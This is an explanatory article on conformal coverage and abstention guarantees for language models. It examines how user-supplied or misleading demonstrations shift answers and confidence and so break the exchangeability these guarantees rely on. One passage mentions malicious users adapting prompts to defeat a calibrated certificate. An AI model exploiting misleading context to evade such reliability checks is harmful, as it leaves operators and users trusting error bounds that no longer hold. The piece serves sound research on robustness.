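# Can abstention guarantees for language models survive demonstrations supplied by users?

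## What a coverage or abstention guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for turning a model's rough confidence scores into a guarantee about how often its output will be right. Researchers have applied it to large language models since 2023, usually to provide one of two guarantees. With a coverage guarantee, the model produces a set of candidate answers that will contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. With an abstention guarantee, the model gives a single answer or declines, and it declines often enough to keep wrong answers below a chosen rate. Both work for any model, good or bad, without access to its training. Both also assume that the cases the model meets in deployment resemble those the operator used to set the system up.

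Suppose the operator of a question-answering service tests the model on held-out questions, sets a confidence threshold below which the service replies that it does not know, and certifies that at most 10% of questions will get a wrong answer. A user then pastes eight worked examples above their question to show the model what kind of answer they want. The operator's test prompts contained no such examples. Whether the 10% limit still applies to this user depends on what the certificate guarantees and which steps of its proof the examples affect.

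A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, made up of an input and the desired output. The context is everything in the prompt besides the question itself, and a zero-shot prompt contains the question with no demonstrations or other user context. Demonstrations affect a model's answers through in-context learning, which Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, describe as a model's ability to make predictions from the context of the input without any update to its weights. They gave the model LLaMA-13B exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, placed one solved question with its correct option before each, and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the new answer. Changing the one solved question changes these probabilities, so they averaged them over ten different one-example prompts per subject.

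### From a confidence score to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, takes the model as finished and needs only some fresh questions with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a short recipe. For multiple-choice questions it runs like this:

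1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the candidate.
2. Take a calibration set of n questions with known answers, run the model on each, and record the score of the right answer.
3. Choose an error level α and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
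4. For a new question, score every candidate and keep those at or below the threshold. The candidates that remain form the prediction set.

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% error level, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.82. The system then keeps every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. If the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the prediction set is A and B. If it gives C a probability of 0.95, the set is C alone. If it gives each option 0.25, the set contains all four and is uninformative.

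The recipe is still valid with very few calibration questions, but it isn't useful. With eight questions and a 10% error level, the threshold should be the ninth smallest score. There are only eight scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every option.

### Why the set contains the right answer

The proof needs one property of the data, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random cases as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed collection. If an operator shuffles a bank of questions, calibrates on the first 99 and deploys on the 100th, the shuffling makes those 100 questions exchangeable.

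The 99 calibration scores and the score of the right answer to the new question make 100 scores, and we assume for simplicity that no two are equal. The 100 cases are exchangeable and the same rule produced all the scores, so the scores are exchangeable too. The new score therefore has probability 1/100 of taking each rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. The right answer enters the prediction set exactly when its score does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so its rank must be at most 90. The probability of that is 90/100, which gives 90% coverage. For other values of n, rounding can push coverage above the target, by at most 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties.

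This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the distribution, but it does require that exchangeable cases produce exchangeable scores. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the scores inherit exchangeability from the data because the same score function applies to every calibration point and to the test point. This is trivially true for an image classifier with frozen weights. A language model's score depends on the entire prompt, so the condition holds only if the rest of the prompt is produced in the same way for the calibration points and the test point.

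The quality of the model affects the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random samples of the possible answers, large enough to reach 90% coverage but useless. Kumar and colleagues found a milder form of this on 16 MMLU subjects. Averaged over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions, coverage was close to 90% in every subject, but the sets were larger for formal logic and college chemistry, where the model was often wrong, than for marketing.

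A guarantee for free-text answers needs one more assumption, because nobody can score every possible sentence. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers from the model, scores each by how often its meaning recurs among the samples and how close that meaning is to the others, and applies the same rank argument. Its guarantee assumes exchangeability and also that at least one sampled answer is correct. If the model cannot answer a question at all, the second assumption fails and the coverage figure does not apply.

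### From prediction sets to abstention

A set of three candidates can help a doctor weighing diagnoses, but most chatbot users want one answer, or an admission that there is none. A system can provide that by computing a confidence for its answer and abstaining whenever the confidence falls below a threshold λ. The operator must choose λ so that errors stay within bounds.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, supply a rule for this. They generalize split conformal prediction from one kind of failure, a set that misses the right answer, to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For abstention, let the loss be 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss over all questions is the joint error. A higher λ can turn a wrong answer into an abstention and can never do the opposite, so the loss qualifies.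 The rule picks the smallest λ for which

(wrong answers on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 99 and a 10% target, the number of wrong answers plus one may not exceed 10, so the operator can lower the threshold as long as the system gives at most 9 wrong answers on the calibration set. The rule adds one because it counts the new question as a wrong answer in advance.

The proof closely resembles the rank argument. An operator who already knew the outcome on the new question could choose the smallest λ at which the system errs on at most 10 of all 100 cases. This ideal threshold would be the same whichever case came last. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being one of the errors is at most 10%. The real operator, who assumes the worst about the new question, chooses a threshold at least as strict as the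 ideal one, and a stricter threshold cannot increase the loss. Split conformal prediction is a special case in which 9 misses are permitted among 99 calibration questions, leaving 90 scores at or below the threshold. The rule is also only slightly stricter than necessary. For independent data and a loss without awkward jumps, the expected loss is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target, or two percentage points here.

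Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their main difficulty was finding a confidence score, because the probability of a whole response depends heavily on its length and so indicates little about whether a long answer is correct. They used agreement among repeated answers instead. In their experiments, Google's Gemini Pro gave its most likely answer and ten more sampled with some randomness, then judged how many of the ten matched the first. If too few matched, the system abstained.

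The method was tested on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about people's schedules that often draw long answers. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, one version of the agreement score produced a joint error of 8.2%, and the system abstained on 11.7% of the questions. Using the response's log-probability as the score produced a similar joint error, 8.4%, but the system abstained on 21.9%. Both scores kept the joint error below the target, but log-probability left almost twice as many questions unanswered. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well.

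Agreement cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors do not void the guarantee, since they count among the permitted 9 in 99, but the system may have to abstain on many good answers to keep the total within that limit. The guarantee also depends on an automatic comparison with a reference answer to decide what counts as an error. On Temporal Sequences, that comparison made 4 mistakes in 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, which is a large gap for a target of 10%.

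### Joint error and selective error

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 80 of those wrong. Its joint error is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%, which meets a 10% target. Its selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, is 80 out of 400, or 20%. Someone reading one of its answers faces the 20% error rate. A system could even answer only 100 of the 1,000 questions, get them all wrong, and still satisfy a 10% bound on joint error.

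Real models produce gaps of this kind. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranks exam questions by the difference between a model's two highest option probabilities and reports the error among the questions with the largest differences. The table below shows the results for Qwen on English questions. The joint error is the product of the first two columns.

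| Answer rate | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 2.0% |

An operator who certifies 10% joint error could let this model answer about 40% of the questions, but more than one in five of those answers would be wrong. To keep selective error at 10%, the operator would have to cut the answer rate to about 20%. On Arabic questions, 35.4% of the most confident fifth of Qwen's answers were wrong, but the joint error was only 7.1%, so a certificate of "at most 10% error" would still be accurate. An operator should state whether the certificate bounds joint or selective error, and give the answer rate next to it.

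Some abstention is unavoidable under a selective guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a model's error without abstention is μ and the target α is lower, any rule that meets the target must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. The best possible rule abstains only on wrong answers. Qwen gets 561 of 1,000 English questions right, which leaves room for about 62 wrong answers at a 10% selective error. The rule must therefore abstain on the other 377 wrong answers, or about 38% of the questions. The system in the table had to abstain on about 80% because the model's confidence is far from perfect at ranking its errors. A better confidence score could narrow that gap, but only a better model or a laxer target would lower the minimum.

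### Testing thresholds one by one

The proof of conformal risk control also fails for selective error, because it assumes a monotone loss and selective error can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose a system answers ten questions and its one mistake is among its five most confident answers. Raising the threshold to keep only those five doubles the selective error from 10% to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs a non-monotone loss for which the risk-control rule lets the expected loss come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The proof may not need monotonicity itself, however. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows separately that monotonicity makes the choice of threshold stable and that stability controls the risk, so a loss that gives stability in some other way would also work.

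The standard tool for such cases is *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The operator lists a grid of thresholds and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The calibration data yield a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing so few errors if that hypothesis were true. The operator then uses the p-values to decide which thresholds to approve, keeping the chance of approving even one whose risk exceeds α below a chosen δ. The simplest way is to test each threshold at level δ divided by the number of thresholds. Fixed sequence testing avoids this division by starting at the strictest threshold, testing each in turn at the full level δ, and stopping at the first failure. The operator may pick any approved threshold, normally the one that lets the model answer the most questions.

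Suppose the target for selective error is 10%, δ is 10%, and the system answers 60 calibration questions at some threshold. If its true selective error were 10%, the chance of 2 or fewer mistakes would be about 5%, and the chance of 3 or fewer about 14%. So the threshold passes with 2 mistakes and fails with 3. Because the sample is small, the operator needs an observed error near 3% to certify 10%. With fewer than 22 answered questions, the threshold fails even if there are no mistakes. Tests therefore have to start at a threshold that leaves enough answers. In their selective classification example, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that left fewer than 25.

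In return, Learn-then-Test gives the operator a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control does. Conformal risk control bounds the error averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, whereas Learn-then-Test bounds the error of the threshold the operator actually got, allowing a chance δ that an unlucky calibration set led to a bad one. Learn-then-Test is stricter even for joint error, where either method applies. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target, conformal risk control permits 9 wrong answers, while Learn-then-Test with a binomial test at δ = 10% permits 5. Learn-then-Test also assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

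*LEC* (2025) aims to control the selective error less conservatively by replacing worst-case confidence bounds with a linear condition. The selective error is at most α exactly when the joint error, the probability that the model answers and is wrong, is at most α times the answer rate. Both the joint error and the answer rate are averages over all questions, which are easier to control than a ratio.

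### Marginal and conditional guarantees

All the guarantees so far are marginal, meaning they hold on average over the cases that arrive. They can therefore hold even when the prediction sets fail for a whole group. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second, coverage is exactly 90%. A conditional guarantee would require 90% coverage within each group or, in its strongest form, for each individual input.

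The same thing can happen with abstention. Say that 95% of the requests to a service are zero-shot and have a joint error of 6%, while the other 5% contain demonstrations and have a joint error of 80%. The overall joint error is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 80% = 9.7%. A 10% certificate would be true of this service, even with both kinds of request in the calibration set in the right proportions, but it would be of no use to the people who supply demonstrations.

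Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, recall the known result that a method guaranteeing exact coverage for every individual input, without assumptions about the distribution, must return vacuous sets. An operator can instead have a guarantee for each group in a list fixed in advance, such as medical topics or data sources. Cherian and colleagues also give evidence that relying on average coverage is a problem in practice. They examined a method that deletes doubtful claims from a model's response so that the remaining text is factual with 90% probability. The guarantee held on average, but the remaining text was substantially less likely to be fully correct when the response was about a subject that is probably rare in the model's training data. Group guarantees would help there if the operator chose the right groups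 beforehand.

A marginal guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. For a fixed calibration set, the true coverage of split conformal prediction is near the target, but the operator does not know its exact value. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% error level, it has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an operator could easily have 87% coverage. With 1,000 questions, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and they recommend a calibration set of about that size.

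### What "distribution-free" leaves out

Papers on conformal methods describe their guarantees as distribution-free. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates use the term to mean that the data may follow any distribution, which need not be normal, smooth or described by a parametric model. But the calibration and deployment data must follow the same distribution, so the guarantee does not extend to every setting where the model is used.

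Kumar and colleagues calibrated on one exam subject and evaluated on another. With a threshold from high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was only about 83%, so the error was around 17% where the certificate allowed 10%. The deviations were smaller between neighboring subjects such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology. Kotte's results for selective error are worse. In cases where the model's error without abstention exceeded the target, a fixed threshold moved from one dataset to another missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers.

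In both experiments the questions changed. The user who supplies eight demonstrations may ask a question that could have come from the operator's calibration set. But the first 99 scores come from zero-shot prompts and the hundredth comes from a prompt with eight demonstrations, so the proof no longer shows that the hundredth score is equally likely to have any rank.

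## How demonstrations change what a model answers and when it abstains

Eight demonstrations placed before a question can change which answer the model ranks first, how confident it is in that answer, and whether it answers or declines. These changes can happen separately. A model can keep its answer but become much more confident in it, or read a document as accurately as before but decline more often. An ordinary accuracy test detects only changes in the answer. An abstention guarantee limits wrong answers whose confidence is above the threshold for answering, so a change in confidence can break the guarantee even if every answer stays the same.

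### Which answer the model gives

The effect of demonstrations on answers is clearest when their labels are wrong. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested 11 language models on 14 text-classification datasets and swapped the labels consistently, so that every sports article might be labeled "business". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones, and 15 points less accurate with random labels. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start, so it was picking up the false pattern and not just guessing.

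Prompts in which every demonstration has the same label can do even more damage. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight demonstrations labeled "cat" and then a description of a dog. The models got at most 12% of these questions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and never with eight. When Liu replaced the labels with a mix of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the labels they see as the full list of permitted answers. Chat formatting reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned Llama model, but it did not help every model family equally.

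More recent and much larger models also follow misleading demonstrations. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 prompts in which several demonstrations follow a false scientific rule and the final question calls for the real-world answer. Among responses that matched either the true answer or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. In the Qwen3 family of base models, going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters raised the score on a standard test of in-context learning from 45% to 72%, but the share of true answers fell from 28% to 24%. Some of these failures may be misreadings of the task, because the prompts only hint that the rule is invalid, for example by presenting it as a personal theory, and users usually want the model to follow the pattern. They would still count as errors under a certificate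 that scores answers against the truth.

Correct demonstrations can also change a model's answers. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), most models did best at natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) when the single demonstration in the prompt had the label "entailment". The demonstration's label also affected how often they predicted each class. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which rearranging the same demonstrations changed accuracy by tens of percentage points.

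Demonstrations can also disrupt a model's original answers without teaching it a new rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models saw sentiment examples with reversed labels. Their predictions matched the reversed label 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another, about the same as guessing between two labels.

### Where the network changes its answer

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal representation. Halawi and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. With correct demonstrations, accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer. With swapped labels, it rose similarly at first, then diverged from the accuracy with correct demonstrations at a "critical layer" and fell. In GPT-J, the divergence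 occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

The later layers were therefore lowering accuracy when labels were swapped. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed out everything after layer 16 in GPT-J, its average accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy with correct labels dropped only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Early exit, which means reading the answer from a middle layer, is thus a possible repair, but the gain was much smaller in GPT-NeoX, from 45.2% to 46.1%.

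Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions in the prompt. Some heads in late layers, which they call false induction heads, attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new question and make those labels more likely. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels, with little loss when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. This suggests that the five heads cause part of the gap, but most of it has some other source.

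Liu found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens gave the right answer almost every time, even when every demonstration was labelled "cat". By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to zero, compared with 49% for balanced labels. The test items were all dogs, so a general bias toward the word "dog" in the middle layers could produce the same early result. An intervention on another model, Pythia-1B, gives stronger evidence. Liu inserted the attention activations at three layers from a run with balanced labels into the run with only "cat" labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost matching the 0.44 from the balanced prompt.

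Li and colleagues searched the last 12 layers of Qwen3-4B for neurons that demonstrations activate and that favor the false rule. The strongest candidates were in the last three layers. Resetting 50 of them to the values they have without demonstrations moved the model slightly toward the true answer, while resetting random neurons had almost no effect. The search didn't cover the earlier layers, which may also contribute.

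### How confident the model is

Most abstention systems that use token probabilities read them after the last layer, when the demonstrations have already affected them. An answer copied from the demonstrations can therefore have a very high probability. When all eight of Liu's demonstrations had the label "foo", four models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability, enough to pass a confidence threshold of 0.9.

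Ordinary demonstrations affect confidence less dramatically, and the effects vary by model and task. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if a model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, the gap for those answers is 20 points. They compared demonstrations drawn at random with demonstrations similar to the question. The figures below are averages over eight classification tasks, or four for Gemini.

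| Model | Error with random demonstrations | Error with similar demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 10.2% | 8.3% |

Results vary more across individual datasets than the averages show. For Phi-4-mini, similar demonstrations cut the error from 23.0% to 9.4% on a dataset about choosing software tools, but raised it from 15.3% to 17.1% on a dataset of product reviews. Adding more demonstrations usually made the models more accurate but reduced calibration error only slightly. On one task, calibration error rose even though accuracy was stable.

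Conformal methods don't need a well-calibrated model. If a model is overconfident by the same amount on the calibration set and in deployment, the threshold compensates for it. But Dhar and colleagues found that the amount depends on which demonstrations are in the prompt, which is a problem because the user chooses those after the operator has fixed the threshold.

Confidence can also change when the answer does not. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and computed the probability of each one after different prompts. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that requested a guess and a probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.5, a model would abstain at the first average and answer at the second. Part of the difference arises because the models had produced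 the answers under the second prompt, which tends to make those answers more probable under that prompt.

Kim and Kang also found that the prompt changed how answers ranked by score. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76% on average, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. If the prompt had changed the scores but not their order, the operator could adjust the threshold and answer the same questions as before. Because the order changed, the two prompts would lead a system to answer different questions even at the same answer rate. Kim and Kang varied instructions, not demonstrations, so their results show that context can change the ranking but don't measure how strongly demonstrations change it.

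### Whether the model answers at all

Many systems also let the model itself decline a question, with or without a numerical threshold. More accurate models aren't necessarily better at deciding when to decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that larger models were hardly better at declining unanswerable questions. But a carefully written system prompt could make models decline more often.

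Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, measured how demonstrations affect whether models answer or abstain. They gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and LLaMA 4 Scout, 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports, and 154 of the questions have no answer in the text. For each question, the model had to copy the passage that answers it or mark the question unanswerable.

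Each model was tested under four conditions. The first had no demonstrations. The second had one, an answerable question about the Findings section of a report. The third added an answerable question about the Impression section, which holds the radiologist's conclusions. The fourth added an unanswerable question about gallbladder stones, paired with a report that described a bile duct stone in a patient without a gallbladder.

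The usual score for this task, F1, measures the overlap in words between the model's passage and the reference. A correct abstention scores 1, and a wrong decision to answer or abstain scores 0. Sinha and McDonald also reported the false-answer rate, which is the share of the 154 unanswerable questions that a model answers, and the over-abstention rate, the share of the 460 answerable questions that it declines. These are the averages over the 13 models:

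| Demonstrations | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| One answerable | 0.698 | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Two answerable | 0.706 | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 0.693 | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Judging by F1 alone, three demonstrations do nearly nothing, since the score goes from 0.692 to 0.693. But the unanswerable demonstration raised over-abstention in 12 of the 13 models. To separate better or worse reading from a change in willingness to answer, Sinha and McDonald split the change in F1 into two sums. Let d be the change in score on a question. Then

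change in F1 = (sum of d over answerable questions answered both times) / 614 + (sum of d over all other questions) / 614.

The first term measures how well the model extracts the passage, and the second measures the effect of changed decisions to answer or abstain. Adding the unanswerable demonstration changed word-overlap F1 by −0.0126, with +0.0001 from extraction and −0.0127 from decisions. A metric that compares clinical findings instead of words gave nearly the same split. For the two answerable demonstrations, 64% of the gain came from decisions when measured by word overlap, but 73% came from better extraction when measured by the clinical metric.

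After the unanswerable demonstration, the models withdrew about three reasonably good answers for every false one. Across the 13 models, it led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions, and three-quarters of the answers withdrawn were reasonably good, with an F1 of at least 0.5. All the withdrawn answers together averaged 0.701, against 0.745 for the answers the models kept, a difference that could be due to chance. On the unanswerable questions, the models withdrew 73 false answers and gave 18 new ones, a net fall of 55.

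LLaMA 4 Scout accounts for 34 of those 55. Its false-answer rate was 26% with no demonstrations, 40% with one answerable demonstration, 34% with two, and 12% once the unanswerable demonstration was included. An operator who had measured 26% before deployment could have been off by about 14 points in either direction, depending on which demonstrations the user supplied. The false-answer rate changed far less for most models, and it fell in only 7 of the 13.

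Sinha and McDonald used a single fixed set of demonstrations, so they can't tell whether other unanswerable examples would have the same effect, or how much of the effect comes simply from having a third example. Their models also reported only a yes-or-no decision, without a confidence that an operator could threshold. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations change a model's own abstentions, but it doesn't show that they make a conformal certificate fail.

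Other results from the same experiment support treating the decision to answer separately from the quality of the answer. With no demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick had almost the same F1 (0.717 and 0.710) but different false-answer rates (11.7% and 22.7%). Keeping a model's answer only when enough of the other 12 models also answered cut the average false-answer rate by 4 points with no detectable change in F1, though it requires 13 model calls per question.

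### Why a stable average can hide errors above the threshold

Even text unrelated to the question can change the answer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

For each question, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the model's accuracy changed between the two conditions. Instability is the average size of this change, ignoring its direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. Random variation between runs would make both measures positive even if the text had no effect, so they estimated this variation from the runs without extra text and subtracted it. The table gives their results in percentage points on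 MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

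GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 19.7 points. Gains on other questions canceled the losses. Changes on individual questions were uncorrelated between models, so testing a second model would not reveal which questions are fragile. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's drop on the worst-affected tenth to 6.4 points.

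Zhang and colleagues also tested a context closer to demonstrations, a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. This context produced the most instability of the four kinds of irrelevant text they tried on GPT-5.4.

The cancellation matters for abstention because a certificate limits only errors in the answers the system gives. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. The system answers the 600 on which the model is most confident and gets 60 of them wrong, for a joint error of 6%. A new context then turns 50 of the confident right answers into confident wrong ones and corrects 50 answers that stay below the confidence threshold. The model still gets 700 questions right, and the system still answers 600. But 110 of the system's answers are now wrong, so the joint error is 11% and a 10% certificate fails.

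The flips could also fall evenly on both sides of the threshold and leave the joint error unchanged. Zhang and colleagues measured correctness, not confidence, so their data don't show how often each case occurs. They found that results tended to change more on questions that a model initially answered inconsistently, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and inconsistency did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

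The certificate can fail even if no answer changes. If the context only makes the model more confident in 50 wrong answers that used to fall below the threshold, the system will give those answers too. It then answers 650 questions and gets 110 wrong, which is again a joint error of 11%, but a test of the model's accuracy shows no change.

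## When demonstrations break exchangeability

A language model's nonconformity score s(x, c, y) depends on the question x, the context c and the candidate answer y. An operator who calibrates zero-shot computes s(x, ∅, y) for the right answer to each calibration question, where ∅ is the empty context. When a user adds demonstrations d to the prompt, the candidate answers are scored by s(x, d, y) instead.

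The rank argument for coverage assumes that the cases are exchangeable and that one rule turns every case into a score, which makes the scores exchangeable too. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) states similar requirements for conformal methods in general: exchangeable data and an algorithm that treats the data points symmetrically. Whether the argument still holds with demonstrations depends on who chooses them, when, and whether that person looks at the question first.

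### Demonstrations that the operator fixes before calibration

If the operator puts the same eight demonstrations in every prompt, during calibration and afterwards, both steps hold. With d fixed, s(x, d, y) depends only on the question and the answer, as the zero-shot score does. Badly chosen demonstrations would make the prediction sets larger, but coverage would stay at the target.

The demonstrations can also differ between questions, as long as a fixed rule picks them. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to select the relevant sentences from a document. Some of its scoring methods retrieve suitable labeled examples for each document from a pool and put them in the prompt. Once the pool is fixed, the retrieved examples depend only on the document, so the score does too and the usual guarantee applies. Since this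 is true for every pool, the guarantee also holds on average over pools.

The demonstration pool has to be separate from the calibration and test data. If it contained the calibration questions, retrieval could find a solved copy of each one, the model would copy the answer, and the calibration scores would be too low. The threshold would then be too strict for new questions, which have no solved copy in the pool. Huang and colleagues also warn against using the calibration data to choose how to combine several scores. By the same logic, an operator who tries ten sets of demonstrations and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets on the calibration questions loses the guarantee unless they recalibrate on fresh questions.

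### Contexts and questions from one stable population

An operator can also calibrate on prompts that include users' own contexts. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) treats each calibration case as a triple of question, correct answer and context. If new triples come from the same distribution, the cases are exchangeable and the model scores them all by the same rule, so the proof still holds.

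This guarantee is marginal, so it depends on how common each kind of context is. Suppose the joint error is 6% with ordinary contexts and 30% with misleading ones. If the share of misleading contexts rises from 10% during calibration to 25% in deployment, the overall joint error rises from 8.4% to 12%. A certificate that bounds the overall joint error at 10% fails once the share passes one in six, even though the error rate for each kind of context stays the same.

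Wynn and colleagues list three reasons why a context may mislead a model: user error, malicious intent and a badly specified task. User errors may well occur at a steady rate, so past prompts can represent future ones. But malicious users can react to the system, so the operator can't learn much about prompts during an attack from those collected before it.

### Demonstrations that users choose after calibration

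Suppose the operator calibrates zero-shot, and a user later puts the same demonstrations d above every question they ask. The user's questions may still be exchangeable with the calibration questions, but 99 scores come from s(x, ∅, y) and the hundredth comes from s(x, d, y), so the second step of the proof fails.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proves the corresponding result for changes in a model's settings, and its argument carries over to demonstrations. Exchangeable scores must all have the same distribution. If the demonstrations change the distribution of the score, the new score is not exchangeable with the calibration scores, and the coverage proof no longer gives the probability of each rank. In the paper's extreme example, every calibration score is 0 and the deployment score is always 1, so the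 threshold is 0 and coverage is zero.

The proof for abstention fails in a similar way. It uses a threshold computed from all 100 cases and relies on the new case being equally likely to be any of them. If only the new case has demonstrations, it may be much more likely than the others to be one of the 10 permitted errors.

When the proof fails, coverage may fall, but Doula and Mühlhäuser point out that a mismatch can also raise it or barely affect it. Demonstrations that help the model can lower the right answer's score, so the sets may contain that answer more often than the operator promised. The certificate doesn't show which of these has happened.

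Since demonstrations come with answers, they could in principle serve as a calibration set. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) does this for synthetic regression problems, scoring the examples in the prompt alongside each candidate answer to the new question. The guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable with the new question and the model to treat them symmetrically, so the paper uses a simplified transformer in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models read from left to right, so they process each demonstration with access only to earlier ones and don't treat them symmetrically. Eight demonstrations would also be too few to exclude any answer at a 10% error level.

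Users can weaken the guarantee more by fitting the demonstrations to each question. Retrieval by a fixed rule also does this, but without harm, because the operator applies the same rule during calibration. A user's rule may be unknown to the operator and may depend on how the model responds. If a user has one set of demonstrations for all questions, someone could at least run the calibration questions with that set and measure the scores. This isn't possible when the user fits them to each question, because nobody knows which demonstrations the user would have chosen for the calibration questions.

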